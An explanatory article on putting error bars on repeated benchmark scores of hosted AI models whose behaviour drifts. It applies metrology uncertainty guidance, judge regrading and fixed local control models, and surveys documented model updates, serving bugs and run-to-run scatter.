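# Error bars for repeated evaluations of a hosted AI model that changes over time: Monte Carlo propagation of drift

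## What uncertainty, drift and a hosted model are

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on a provider's servers. Users send it requests through a programming interface (an API), but they don't control the software that serves it or its weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. People test hosted models by sending a set of questions and scoring the answers, and often repeat the test weeks or months later. Each score needs an error bar, a range showing how far the score may lie from the quantity the tester wants to know. Metrology, the science of measurement, has well-established rules for calculating such ranges, but they are harder to apply to a hosted model than to a steel bar, mostly because the provider can change the model between tests.

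Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, ran into this problem while building a check on companies that resell access to models. They used the same setup to give Google's Gemini 3 Flash puzzles of a fixed type and difficulty on four dates about two weeks apart. At the low reasoning setting, accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. The advantage of a higher setting over a lower one was 0.07 on one date and 0.26 on another. They concluded that results from one date may not be a valid reference for another.

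A tester who had run the puzzles on only one of those dates would have reported one score with the usual error bar. If a model answers n questions and gets a fraction p of them right, that error bar starts from

u = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

A single answer, scored 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability of scoring 1. Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, and the standard uncertainty u is the square root of the result. If p = 0.71 and n = 400, then u = 0.023, and the usual 95% range, p ± 1.96u, runs from 0.67 to 0.75. A score of 0.87 is about 7u above p.

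The formula works for sampling noise, the scatter in a score that arises because the model's answers vary from one request to the next. It assumes that every answer comes from one unchanging distribution. This is usually reasonable within a session, meaning one run of the whole test that is short enough to treat the model as unchanged. If the questions are fixed and some are harder than others, the formula is conservative, because repeat runs scatter somewhat less than it predicts. Between sessions, the assumption fails as soon as the provider changes anything that affects the answers. A larger n does not help then, because even a million answers collected in October only give a very precise score for October.

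Drift is change over time in the expected score when the tester holds the test fixed. An update is a change to the hosted system at one moment, announced or not, which can move the expected score in a single step. Updates are common enough to plan for. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) lists 37 likely changes among 189 API endpoints over a little more than four months. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracks GPT models on identical prediction tasks for 18 months and reports one large shift in error that came within a day, at an endpoint change on 20 November 2024.

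### What can change behind an unchanged name

The weights are the most obvious thing that could change. Some model names, such as OpenAI's chat-latest, are aliases that the provider can point to a different model. According to the *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI moved chat-latest to a newer model on 6 August and again on 7 October 2026, so a tester who used that name in July and in November tested different models.

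The same weights can also give different answers. A server can store and multiply them at lower precision, meaning in a coarser number format, to save memory and time. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) lists precision, software library version and batch size (the number of requests the server processes together) among the things that alter a model's output even when the model always picks its most likely next word. A tester can fix all three when running a model on their own machine, but not when the model is hosted.

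Serving software changes for ordinary engineering reasons. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40% faster with its weights unchanged, which may not have affected anyone's scores. A bug fix later that year certainly could affect them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and three days later it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. It recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. A visual test from 23 September and one from 26 September therefore measured two different systems under the same name.

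A provider can also change the system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's message and that the user often cannot see. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record such a change on 22 January 2026, when the company rewrote the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT to make it more conversational. The system prompt can also change without anyone deciding to change it. In many open models, the template, which is the code that formats a request, inserts the current date into the system prompt, so an unchanged evaluation sends a different prompt each day. Zahran and colleagues tested this effect across six models and four benchmarks, and found that swapping one plausible date for another switched a median 6.6% of answers between right and wrong. The total score moved only about two points because most of the switches cancelled out. None of the eleven evaluation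 packages they audited fixes the date by default. When a provider applies the template on its own servers, the tester neither controls nor records any date that it adds.

The last items on the list are routing and reasoning settings. A router is software that decides where a request goes, possibly to a different model. Reasoning effort sets how much the model works through a problem before it answers; GPT-6 Astra, for instance, offers five levels from low to max. If testers buy access through a relay, which is a reseller between them and the provider, the relay can also change both. Zhang and colleagues confirmed with models from four major providers that a request with an altered effort setting goes through without an error. Nothing in the reply shows how much effort the model used. Some gateways treat the two highest levels as "high", according to their own documentation.

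### What a snapshot promises

Providers partly address drift by offering snapshots, which are model versions that have their own names and are presented as fixed. Snapshot names can include a date, but newer ones often don't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent", and the only snapshot it lists is the undated gpt-6-astra. This broad wording doesn't distinguish the model's weights from the rest of the hosted system. OpenAI also calls the model behind chat-latest a snapshot, while warning that it will regularly replace that model, so the term alone is a poor guide to whether a model will stay fixed.

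Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* is more exact. Each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot, whose weights and configuration Anthropic does not update; a new version gets a new ID. This applies to both newer undated names, such as claude-opus-5, and dated ones, such as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001. (Some older models also have short aliases, which point to the most recent dated snapshot and carry no such guarantee.) The guarantee covers the model but not the infrastructure around it. Anthropic says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change over time, occasionally producing "minor differences in observable behavior". It lists an infrastructure update as the most likely cause when a user notices a stable model behaving differently.

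Google promises less, saying that its stable models "usually don't change". Its "latest" aliases move to each new release after two weeks' notice by email, and Google describes its experimental models as not stable. It lists Gemini 3 Flash, whose accuracy ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, as a preview model. Google promises at least two weeks' notice of deprecation for preview models, but does not say it will keep them constant in the meantime.

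Testing a snapshot is therefore well worth doing, because it rules out replaced weights as a cause of drift. This justifies a smaller but still nonzero allowance for drift. No provider quoted here quantifies "minor" or "usually".

### The metrology guidance

The rules for measurement uncertainty come from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which eight international organisations run. The director of one of them, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), chairs it. The others are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), and bodies for electrical engineering, clinical chemistry, laboratory accreditation, chemistry and physics. Seven of the eight prepared the original uncertainty guide in 1993 and created the committee in 1997.

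Three of its documents matter for drifting scores:

- The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, sets out the general rules. The current text is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), with the number JCGM 100:2008, a lightly corrected version of the 1995 edition.
- JCGM 101:2008 is the GUM's first supplement and adds a Monte Carlo method, which works by random sampling. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) reprints it in full.
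- JCGM GUM-6:2020 explains how to build the formula that connects the measurements to the quantity of interest, and has a clause on drift and other effects that depend on time. It is available as OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2020).

The committee wrote all three with physical and chemical quantities in mind. The mathematics also applies to test scores, but the decades of experience with how voltmeters and balances drift do not.

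The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. GUM-6 calls for a specification tight enough that the measurand has a single value for all practical purposes, and notes that this often requires stating a place and a time. For example, the length of a gauge block, a metal standard of length, is specified at 20 °C. For a hosted model, the measurand has to include the date or period it refers to. If accuracy moves by 0.16 in a matter of weeks, "the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash" is too loose, whereas "the expected accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash on this test on 1 November 2026" is specific enough.

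Standard uncertainty, written u, is uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation, such as the 0.023 above. JCGM 101 defines a coverage interval as one that contains the measurand with a stated probability, such as 95%, "based on the information available". The range from 0.67 to 0.75 is a defensible 95% interval for the expected score during the session, but as an interval for the following month it leaves out the information that providers change their systems. GUM-6 warns that omitting a known effect can make the uncertainty unrealistically small and can even make the value wrong.

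JCGM 101 divides the work into three stages: formulation, propagation and summarising. In formulation, the tester defines the measurand, identifies the input quantities it depends on, writes the formula that connects them, and assigns each input a probability distribution that expresses what the tester knows about it. Inputs that depend on one another need a joint distribution. Propagation carries these distributions through the formula to get a distribution for the measurand. Summarising extracts from that distribution a best estimate (its mean), a standard uncertainty (its standard deviation) and a coverage interval. Only formulation requires knowledge of the thing under test. The other two stages are computation, to whatever numerical accuracy the tester wants, and cannot account for drift if the formula omits it.

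The simplest way to propagate is the GUM's law of propagation of uncertainty. If the measurand is a sum of independent inputs, Y = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N, their squared standard uncertainties add:

u(y)² = u(x₁)² + u(x₂)² + … + u(x_N)².

For other formulas, each term is also multiplied by the square of a sensitivity coefficient, which is the rate at which Y changes with that input. If the inputs are not independent, the sum also includes covariance terms.

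Suppose a tester runs one session in October and wants the expected score on 1 November. Let X₁ be the expected score during the session, with estimate 0.71 and standard uncertainty 0.023. Let X₂ be the change between the session and 1 November. The tester has no more reason to expect a rise than a fall, so the estimate of X₂ is zero, with a standard uncertainty of, say, 0.05. The expected score on 1 November is X₁ + X₂, and its best estimate is still 0.71. Its standard uncertainty is √(0.023² + 0.05²) = 0.055, more than double the figure for sampling noise alone, and the 95% interval widens to 0.60–0.82. Quadrupling the number of questions would only reduce the combined standard uncertainty to 0.051.

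It is standard practice to include an input whose value is zero but whose uncertainty is not. GUM-6 does this for the gauge block. Even when the laboratory thermometer reads exactly 20 °C and the temperature correction is zero, the correction's uncertainty belongs in the result. The weak point of the example is the 0.05, which is pure assumption. If the score on 1 November turned out to be 0.87, even the wider interval would have missed it.

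For a sum, the law of propagation of uncertainty gives the right standard uncertainty whatever the distributions of the inputs. Using it to calculate a 95% interval also requires the distribution of the result to be close to a bell curve or the heavier-tailed t-distribution. Updates can break that condition. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nothing has changed since the session and a 10% chance that an update has cut the expected score by 0.15. Leaving sampling noise aside, the change has a mean of −0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.045, so the usual 1.96u gives an interval from −0.103 to +0.073. That interval contains the true change 90% of the time instead of 95%, and it misses the true change whenever the update happened. The Monte Carlo method of JCGM 101 avoids this problem by drawing the inputs at random many times and keeping the whole resulting distribution, including both peaks.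 This requires no further requests to the model.

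## Deciding what the score refers to and which changes count as error

In metrology, drift is usually a problem with the equipment. For example, the resistance of a laboratory's reference resistor may rise between calibrations, making every measurement that relies on it slightly wrong. The laboratory can normally assume that the object being measured stays the same, but a hosted model may itself change. If an update cuts a model's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.71, a test that gives 0.78 before the update and 0.71 after it is right both times. The 0.07 drop is a real change in the measurand, and a tester who treats it as measurement error may average away the information they needed.

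GUM-6 lists drift of the measuring system separately from instability of the object under test. The tester still has to work out which has happened and, if the object itself changed, whether that matters for the question at hand.

Let μ(t) be the hosted model's expected score at time t on an unchanged test. A session at time t then gives

s(t) = μ(t) + b(t) + e,

where b(t) is the shift from changes in the test since the first session, such as a stricter judge (the model or program that grades the answers), and e is sampling noise. Both b(t) and e are errors whatever the question. Changes in μ(t) may or may not be.

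### Five quantities a score could refer to

| Measurand | Formula | Role of drift in μ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score on the test date t₁ | Y = μ(t₁) | None, if the session is short |
| Average over the period from t₁ to t₂ | Y = ∫ μ(t) dt / (t₂ − t₁), integrated from t₁ to t₂ | Part of the quantity, and a source of uncertainty for the days without a session |
| Score on a later date of use, h after the last session at t₁ | Y = μ(t₁ + h) = μ(t₁) + [μ(t₁ + h) − μ(t₁)] | A correction (the bracket), often zero, with its own uncertainty |
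| Difference between two dates | Y = μ(t₂) − μ(t₁) | The answer sought |
| Score of one fixed set of weights w under stated serving conditions c₀ | Y = m(w, c₀) | An error: a correction if the tester knows its size, otherwise a source of uncertainty |

Suppose a tester runs sessions on 1 September and 1 October, gets scores of 0.78 and 0.71, and has ruled out any change in the test. The expected score on 1 October is then about 0.71, and the September session doesn't affect that estimate. The difference in expected score between the two dates is about −0.07. The error bars on both the October score and the difference need to cover only sampling noise.

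The average over September is harder to estimate. If the score fell steadily, the average is 0.745. If it fell in one step, the average could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78, depending on the day of the update. Treating every day as equally likely adds a standard uncertainty of 0.07/√12 = 0.020 to the sampling noise. Running more sessions during the month would shrink this term, but asking more questions per session would not. GUM-6 draws the same distinction between a value at one moment and a value over a period for factory emissions, where the measurand could be the concentration of a pollutant at the moment of sampling or the total mass released over a calendar year.

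If the score refers to a later date of use, the tester has to convert the result from one set of conditions to another, which is routine in metrology. A gas company, for example, meters gas at the pipeline's temperature and pressure, reports the volume at those named in the contract, and includes the conversion in its measurement model. GUM-6 separates effects understood well enough to correct from those whose size, and perhaps even sign, is unknown. Drift between the last session and the date of use is usually in the second group, so the tester applies a correction of zero and gives it an uncertainty, as in the earlier example for 1 November. A steady trend over many sessions might justify a nonzero correction.

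The fifth measurand suits a researcher who wants to know what a set of weights can do. It is the hardest to measure on a hosted model, because the provider chooses the serving conditions and the tester can't hold them at c₀. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, sent 1.35 million requests to ten hosted models and treated the model version, the form of the request and the serving date as parts of the measured system. In effect, this replaces the fifth measurand with the first, which seems the honest choice when the weights are secret. When anyone can download the weights, a tester can estimate the effect of serving. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) does this by measuring how far a third party's hosted endpoint departs from a trusted deployment of the same weights.

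### Fixed items or a sample of items

The measurand also has to specify which questions it covers. In GUM-6's example of hardness testing, the measurand can be the hardness at one specified point on a piece of metal or the mean hardness of the whole material. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes an equivalent distinction for AI tests between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

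The choice changes the error bar. Take a test with two items that the model gets right with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and ask each once. The expected score is 0.5, so the binomial formula gives a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.125 and u = 0.35. But the items are fixed, and the only randomness is in the answers. Each answer has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the variance of their average is (0.09 + 0.09)/4 = 0.045 and u is 0.21. In general, for items with success rates pᵢ and mean p,

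p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

Here that is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. The 0.16 comes from differences in difficulty between items. It belongs in the error bar if the evaluator sampled the items at random from a larger population and wants to generalize to it, but not if every session uses the same items.

NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, makes the same point with real tests: dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. In one example, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, one about small data tables and the other about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but the table questions differed more from one another. The binomial formula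 would give both tasks the same sampling noise, although repeat runs of the table task should vary less.

The gap matters most for comparisons over time, because error bars that are too wide can hide drift. With 400 fixed items, half with a success probability of 0.1 and half with 0.9, the binomial formula gives u = 0.025 per session, but the correct figure is 0.015. For a difference between two sessions, each figure grows by a factor of √2, to 0.035 and 0.021. A drop of 0.05 is therefore 1.4u by the binomial formula but 2.4u by the correct one.

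In practice nobody knows the pᵢ, but asking every question twice in a session is enough to estimate the noise. If D of the n questions get one right and one wrong answer, the standard uncertainty of the session's average over both rounds is about √D/(2n). With D = 72 and n = 400, that is 0.011, which matches the single-round uncertainty of 0.015 divided by √2.

A tester who wants to estimate the change across a wider population of items can still reuse the same items. They subtract each item's first-session score from its second-session score, then divide the standard deviation of these differences by √n to get the standard error of the mean change. Item difficulty cancels, leaving sampling noise and any variation in how much each item's success rate changed. Using fresh items in every session brings back the variation in difficulty, which makes the same drop harder to detect. The big advantage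 of fresh items is that the model can't have seen them before.

### What can change on the tester's side

Clause 9.3 of GUM-6 describes finding all the effects that act on a measurement as one of the most demanding parts of building a model for it, and offers fifteen headings as a starting point. Several carry over directly:

- *Instability of the artefact or material* is the hosted model changing.
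- *Drift of the measuring system* covers the judge and the test software.
- *External influences* cover live websites and online tools.
- *Sampling* covers the choice of questions.

According to the clause, effects may also depend on one another, and assessing several together is often more practical than assessing each separately.

Judges have the best-documented drift. A judge that is itself a hosted model can change behind its name in all the ways the tested model can. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warned that providers may retire or update such judges without notice, and recommended revalidating judges periodically. Measurements of judge drift followed in 2026.

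Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, used two hosted judges, Claude and Gemini, to label how models respond to stereotypes. When they labelled 150 archived answers again a day later, Gemini withdrew the label "endorses the stereotype" from 24 of the 75 answers that had carried it, and gave it to none of the others. Claude withdrew it from none. The likely cause was the command-line program that sent the requests to Gemini. It had updated itself between the two rounds and was adding about 520 tokens (word fragments) ahead of the tester's own prompt. Drift like this can reverse a conclusion. Gemini first put one model's endorsement rate at 12.5%, and at 8.5% in a later batch. In that same batch, a compressed version of the model scored 11.2%. Compared with the old figure, compression appears to lower endorsement by 1.3 points; compared with the same-day figure, it raises it by 2.7. (The same-day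 intervals overlap, so neither number is strong evidence about compression.)

Larger shifts occur when someone knowingly replaces the judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade the same student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. Every version change shifted the grades by more than chance would explain, with the largest shift reaching 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. All the judges ran on one cloud platform, and each comparison combines the effect of new weights with that of any other differences in how the models were served. A tester who relies on the grades is still affected by both.

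Human graders' standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. For the same pairs of fixed model versions, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and individual voters became harsher over time. Among votes that picked a winner, the share that went to the stronger model showed no trend in 2024, so preferences between two answers were more stable than judgments of whether an answer was good enough.

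Exact-match marking by a program avoids judge drift as long as nobody edits the program, but the rest of the test software can still change. A new version may format prompts differently, cut answers off sooner or retry failed requests more often. Some prompt templates insert the current date, which changes the prompt even without a new version. If the test lets the model browse the web, pages disappear and search rankings change. Saved copies of the pages prevent this but make the test less realistic.

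If the test questions leak into the training data of a new version, its score on them can rise without any improvement on similar questions. This rise counts as drift in μ if the score refers to benchmark accuracy on the fixed list, because the model does now answer those questions better, but as an error caused by a fault in the test if the score refers to generalized accuracy, which treats the questions as a sample.

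### Regrading archived answers

If the tester has kept every answer in full, the current judge can grade the old ones again. Write s(A, J) for the average score that judge J gives to the answers from session A. Between session 1 with judge 1 and session 2 with judge 2, the total change splits exactly:

s(2, 2) − s(1, 1) = [s(2, 2) − s(1, 2)] + [s(1, 2) − s(1, 1)].

The first bracket compares new and old answers under the same judge, so it estimates the change in the hosted model. The second compares two gradings of the same old answers, so any difference must come from the judge.

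Suppose a model scores 0.74 in October and 0.66 in December on a test of 400 fixed items, and each score has a standard uncertainty of 0.015. The apparent change is −0.08, with u = √(0.015² + 0.015²) = 0.021 and a 95% interval from −0.12 to −0.04. When the December judge regrades the October answers, they score 0.70, so half of the drop came from the judge. The change in the model is 0.66 − 0.70 = −0.04, still with u = 0.021. Its interval runs from −0.08 to 0.00, so the evidence for a decline is borderline.

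The apparent change and the judge shift are not independent, because both include the original October grades, which cancel in the subtraction. If the judge changed 24 grades from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, the judge shift of −0.04 has a standard uncertainty of 0.014. Adding the squares of the two uncertainties would then give a combined uncertainty of 0.025 instead of the correct 0.021.

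Regrading only part of the archive saves money but adds noise. In this example, the grade changes have a standard deviation of 0.28 per answer, so regrading a random 100 of the 400 answers would add an uncertainty of √(0.28²/100 × (1 − 100/400)) = 0.024 and raise the combined uncertainty to 0.032. If the sample over-represents some kinds of answer, as Ferrara's did with endorsements, the tester has to reweight it to match the full set. Sunkavalli found that 20 regraded essays were enough to detect four of the five judge changes, and that detecting the smallest would take about 100.

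In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) built a continuous version of this control. The current judge regularly regrades a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled, and a statistical alarm goes off if its grades move away from the human ones. Because the answers never change, a real change in the tested system can't affect their grades. In simulations that replayed an actual change of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the alarm detected the change in 60 of 60 runs with 200 labelled answers and one regrade for every five new items. With 50 answers and one regrade for every twenty items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60. When Li made the judge much harsher, the sparse version wrongly attributed the change to the tested system in 48 of 60 runs, because the main monitor's alarm went off long before the alarm on the regraded answers. Human labels can also show which of two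 judges is closer to the intended standard, while regrading alone can only show that they differ.

The subtraction is safe if the new judge shifts all grades by about the same amount, which doesn't always happen. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on a fixed set of research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations on both a small hand-built set and a larger pool, so a correction from one would have worked for the other. The new Gemma judge was stricter by 0.30 on the small set but by only 0.11 on the pool, where the direction of its shift depended on the proposal's quality. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the pool the same score, a problem that subtraction can't fix.

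This matters for drift because a hosted model that has changed will produce answers unlike those in the archive. If the old judge is still available, it can grade the new answers too. That gives a second estimate of the model's change, s(2, 1) − s(1, 1), and a large gap between the two estimates suggests that the judge shift depends on the answers. But the old judge may not be available. The provider of one of Sunkavalli's twelve judges withdrew access partway through the study.

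Regrading also doesn't remove the effects of changes that occurred before grading. A dead website or a new prompt format affects December's answers but not October's, so the estimate of the model's change includes its effect. The estimate also includes the effect of leaked items.

### Running a fixed local model beside the hosted one

A local model with fixed weights can catch many of these other changes. The tester downloads an open-weight model, freezes it together with the software that runs it, and gives it the full test in every session. If h is the hosted model's score and c is the control's, the estimated change in the hosted model is

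(h₂ − h₁) − (c₂ − c₁).

Suppose the hosted model goes from 0.74 to 0.66 as before, and the control goes from 0.52 to 0.47. The control can't have changed, so the tester attributes its −0.05 to the test and to sampling noise. The corrected change in the hosted model is −0.08 + 0.05 = −0.03. With a standard uncertainty of 0.015 on each of the four scores, u for the corrected change is 0.030, and the interval runs from −0.09 to +0.03. The correction removes a bias but adds noise. Running the control ten times per session would cut u to 0.022 without more calls to the hosted model. A tester who uses this correction shouldn't also subtract the judge shift of −0.04, because the control's scores already include it.

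The largest test of this idea comes from Chatbot Arena. For each frequently judged fixed version, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly shift in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include that version, then subtracted it from the version's own results. This reduced the average trend from +1.40 to +0.19 points a month. Some of the fixed versions were snapshots on providers' servers rather than local copies, so a different system prompt or output limit could have affected their answers. To check for this, they looked at answer length and found that the trend was still +1.16 among models whose answers had stayed about equally long.

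A control model on someone else's server is therefore a worse choice than one run locally, even if its weights are public. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a hosted open-weight model as a service that varies between providers and over time. The software that runs a local control also needs to stay fixed. When Ferrara regenerated answers from three compressed models with the same weights, settings and random seeds but a different version of the software that ran them, one result moved from a 28.4-point loss to a 25.5-point loss. That change was within the result's original error bar, but a control that moves by about three points is a poor reference for measuring drift of that size.

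The correction also assumes that changes to the test affect both models equally, which they may not. A stricter judge may penalise a weak local model more than a strong hosted one, and a control that already fails nearly every question can't score much lower. A broken search tool doesn't affect a control that never calls it. The tester can allow for unequal effects by adding an input with an estimate of zero and its own uncertainty. If that uncertainty is 0.02, u rises from 0.022 back up to 0.030, so the ten runs per session bring little benefit. A control of similar strength to the hosted model, with access to the same tools, keeps this added uncertainty small.

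Neither regrading nor a local control can reveal leaked items, because the archived answers and frozen weights both predate the leak. A leak is likely if a new version of the hosted model improves on the old items but not on new, comparable ones that its developer can't have seen. Testers can generate such items for each session, as Zhang and colleagues did by changing the numbers in puzzles of a fixed type and size, or they can keep a set of items secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that a NIST programme launched in July 2026 tests models on data that their developers cannot access. An outside tester of a hosted model has less control over secrecy, because every session sends the questions to the provider.

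## How much hosted models have been seen to change

Ideally, a tester would use past experience to set the uncertainty for drift, such as the 0.05 assumed earlier for the weeks before 1 November. But few people have repeated the same test on the same hosted model for long, and fewer have reported enough detail to separate a change in the model from sampling noise. The record contains some unmistakable step changes, several temporary faults and a lot of scatter, but almost no good evidence of slow trends.

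### Sudden steps

The longest series, in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, covers 18 months, with data up to December 2025. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology repeatedly asked GPT models to predict the band gaps of the same compounds. A band gap is the energy an electron in a material needs before it can carry current, and in their data it ranges from 0 to 8 electronvolts (eV). They kept the prompts fixed, asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. They scored the predictions by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, so lower is better.

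GPT-4 was the steadiest model. Its mean error was 1.3 eV, and its largest departure from that mean was 9%. The largest departure was 13% for fine-tuned GPT (which had extra training on the task), 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure comes from the one-day shift of 20 November 2024. The researchers describe that shift as nearly half a unit of RMSE, but 43% of GPT-4o's mean error of 1.9 eV is 0.8 eV, so the shift's size is less clear than its date.

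If the errors follow a bell curve, an RMSE from n compounds has a relative standard uncertainty of about 1/√(2n), which is 7% for 100 compounds and 2% for 1,000. Reusing the same compounds makes the real noise smaller than this. The paper's main text does not give n for the repeated test. With 100 compounds, noise could account for most of the 9% and 13% departures, but with 1,000 it could account for little of either. The 43% departure is too large to be noise in either case.

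In the best-known comparison, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) tested the March and June versions of GPT-4. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites their most striking result, a fall in accuracy at identifying prime numbers from 84% to 51%. Sampling noise can't explain a drop that large. Even with only 100 questions per version, the difference would have a standard uncertainty of 0.06, and the fall of 0.33 is more than five times that.

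It is less clear what had changed. Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that parts of the study measured changes in behavior and formatting instead of lost ability. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so a score of 51% may only show that the June version nearly always gave the same answer. In the coding part, the June version often wrapped its code in formatting marks, and the test counted this as a failure because the code wouldn't run as it stood. Both drops are still real changes in μ for a tester whose measurand is the score on that exact test, but it would be misleading to read them as a loss of mathematical or programming skill.

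Replacing one model version with the next can change scores substantially in either direction. *The Moving Target* (2026) compares successive versions of open-weight chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Across 40 comparisons, the average absolute change was 8.0 percentage points, whereas chance alone would have produced about 2.2. If the changes are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 10 points. Newer versions weren't reliably better, and on a test of truthfulness they scored 3.1 points lower on average. These models were not hosted, but the figures give a rough idea of what to expect when a provider points an alias such as chat-latest at a new model.

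### Temporary faults

Some step changes in a hosted model's performance are temporary. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. According to the company's status page, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), one bug affected a "small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. The company had already reported a separate fault in Opus 4 and 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours.

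At the worst hour, on 31 August, a routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. If a fault affects a share f of requests and lowers their success rate by d, the expected score falls by f × d. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right but only 50% on requests affected by the fault. With f = 0.16 the score falls by 0.048, and with f = 0.01 it falls by 0.003. At this accuracy, the difference between two sessions of 400 questions has a standard uncertainty u of 0.028, so the first drop is only 1.7u and the second is too small to detect.

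This helps explain why the faults took so long to find. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation and opened its investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* dates the main routing fix to 4 September, but the fix reached Google Cloud's Vertex AI only on 16 September and Amazon's Bedrock on 18 September. Two testers who used the same model through different platforms in mid-September could have measured different systems.

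In 2026 a similar episode affected Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, but not the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes, all resolved by 20 April. According to LeadDev, the company cut the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March, and on 26 March introduced a bug that made the model discard its earlier reasoning. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that the third change was a system prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls. The changes reached different users at different times, so the symptoms varied widely. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the complaints lasted six weeks. A tester who called the API would have seen none of this, which is a good reason to include the product or interface in the definition of the measurand.

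OpenAI's faults were shorter. Editor J reports that on 15 May 2026 the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, acknowledged two bugs that had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex for 48 hours, and announced a complete fix the next day. The image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna that September also lasted about three days. A tester who runs one short session every 30 days has about a 10% chance of catching a particular three-day fault. If a session falls during a fault, its score is a poor estimate of the model's performance over the following month.

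### Slow trends

None of these studies demonstrates a steady rise or fall in a hosted model, although that is the easiest kind of drift to put into a formula. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues looked for trends in 16 models during the second half of August 2026 and found none, but two weeks is a short time. The clearest recorded trend is the rise in "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena, which was due mostly to the voters.

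Providers release changes at particular moments, so we would expect scores to change in steps, although several steps can look like a trend. If a provider moves 10% of its traffic to new software each day, the expected score changes gradually over ten days. The Sonnet 4 bug grew in a similar way at the end of August, and the overlapping changes to Claude Code could easily have looked like a slow decline in monthly averages. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows one to three separate changes at individual endpoints over a few months, which also fits occasional steps. This evidence does not rule out slow trends, because a convincing search for them would need frequent sessions over many months.

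### Run-to-run scatter

Scores also vary when the model hasn't changed. Many testers try to prevent this by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. On some tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points.

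GPT-4o's results on college mathematics show how such a range can arise. When the prompt included worked examples, the model answered 44 of the 100 questions correctly in all ten runs and 12 incorrectly in all ten. The other 44 switched between right and wrong. Even if each of those 44 were a coin toss, the standard uncertainty of a run would be only √(44 × 0.25)/100 = 0.033. But the range of ten runs is on average about 3.1 times the standard uncertainty of one run, so a tester should expect a gap of up to about 0.10 between the best and worst. (The paper also reports a gap of up to 70 points. That figure compares the best answer to every question across the ten runs with the worst answer to every question, and no single run varied by that much.)

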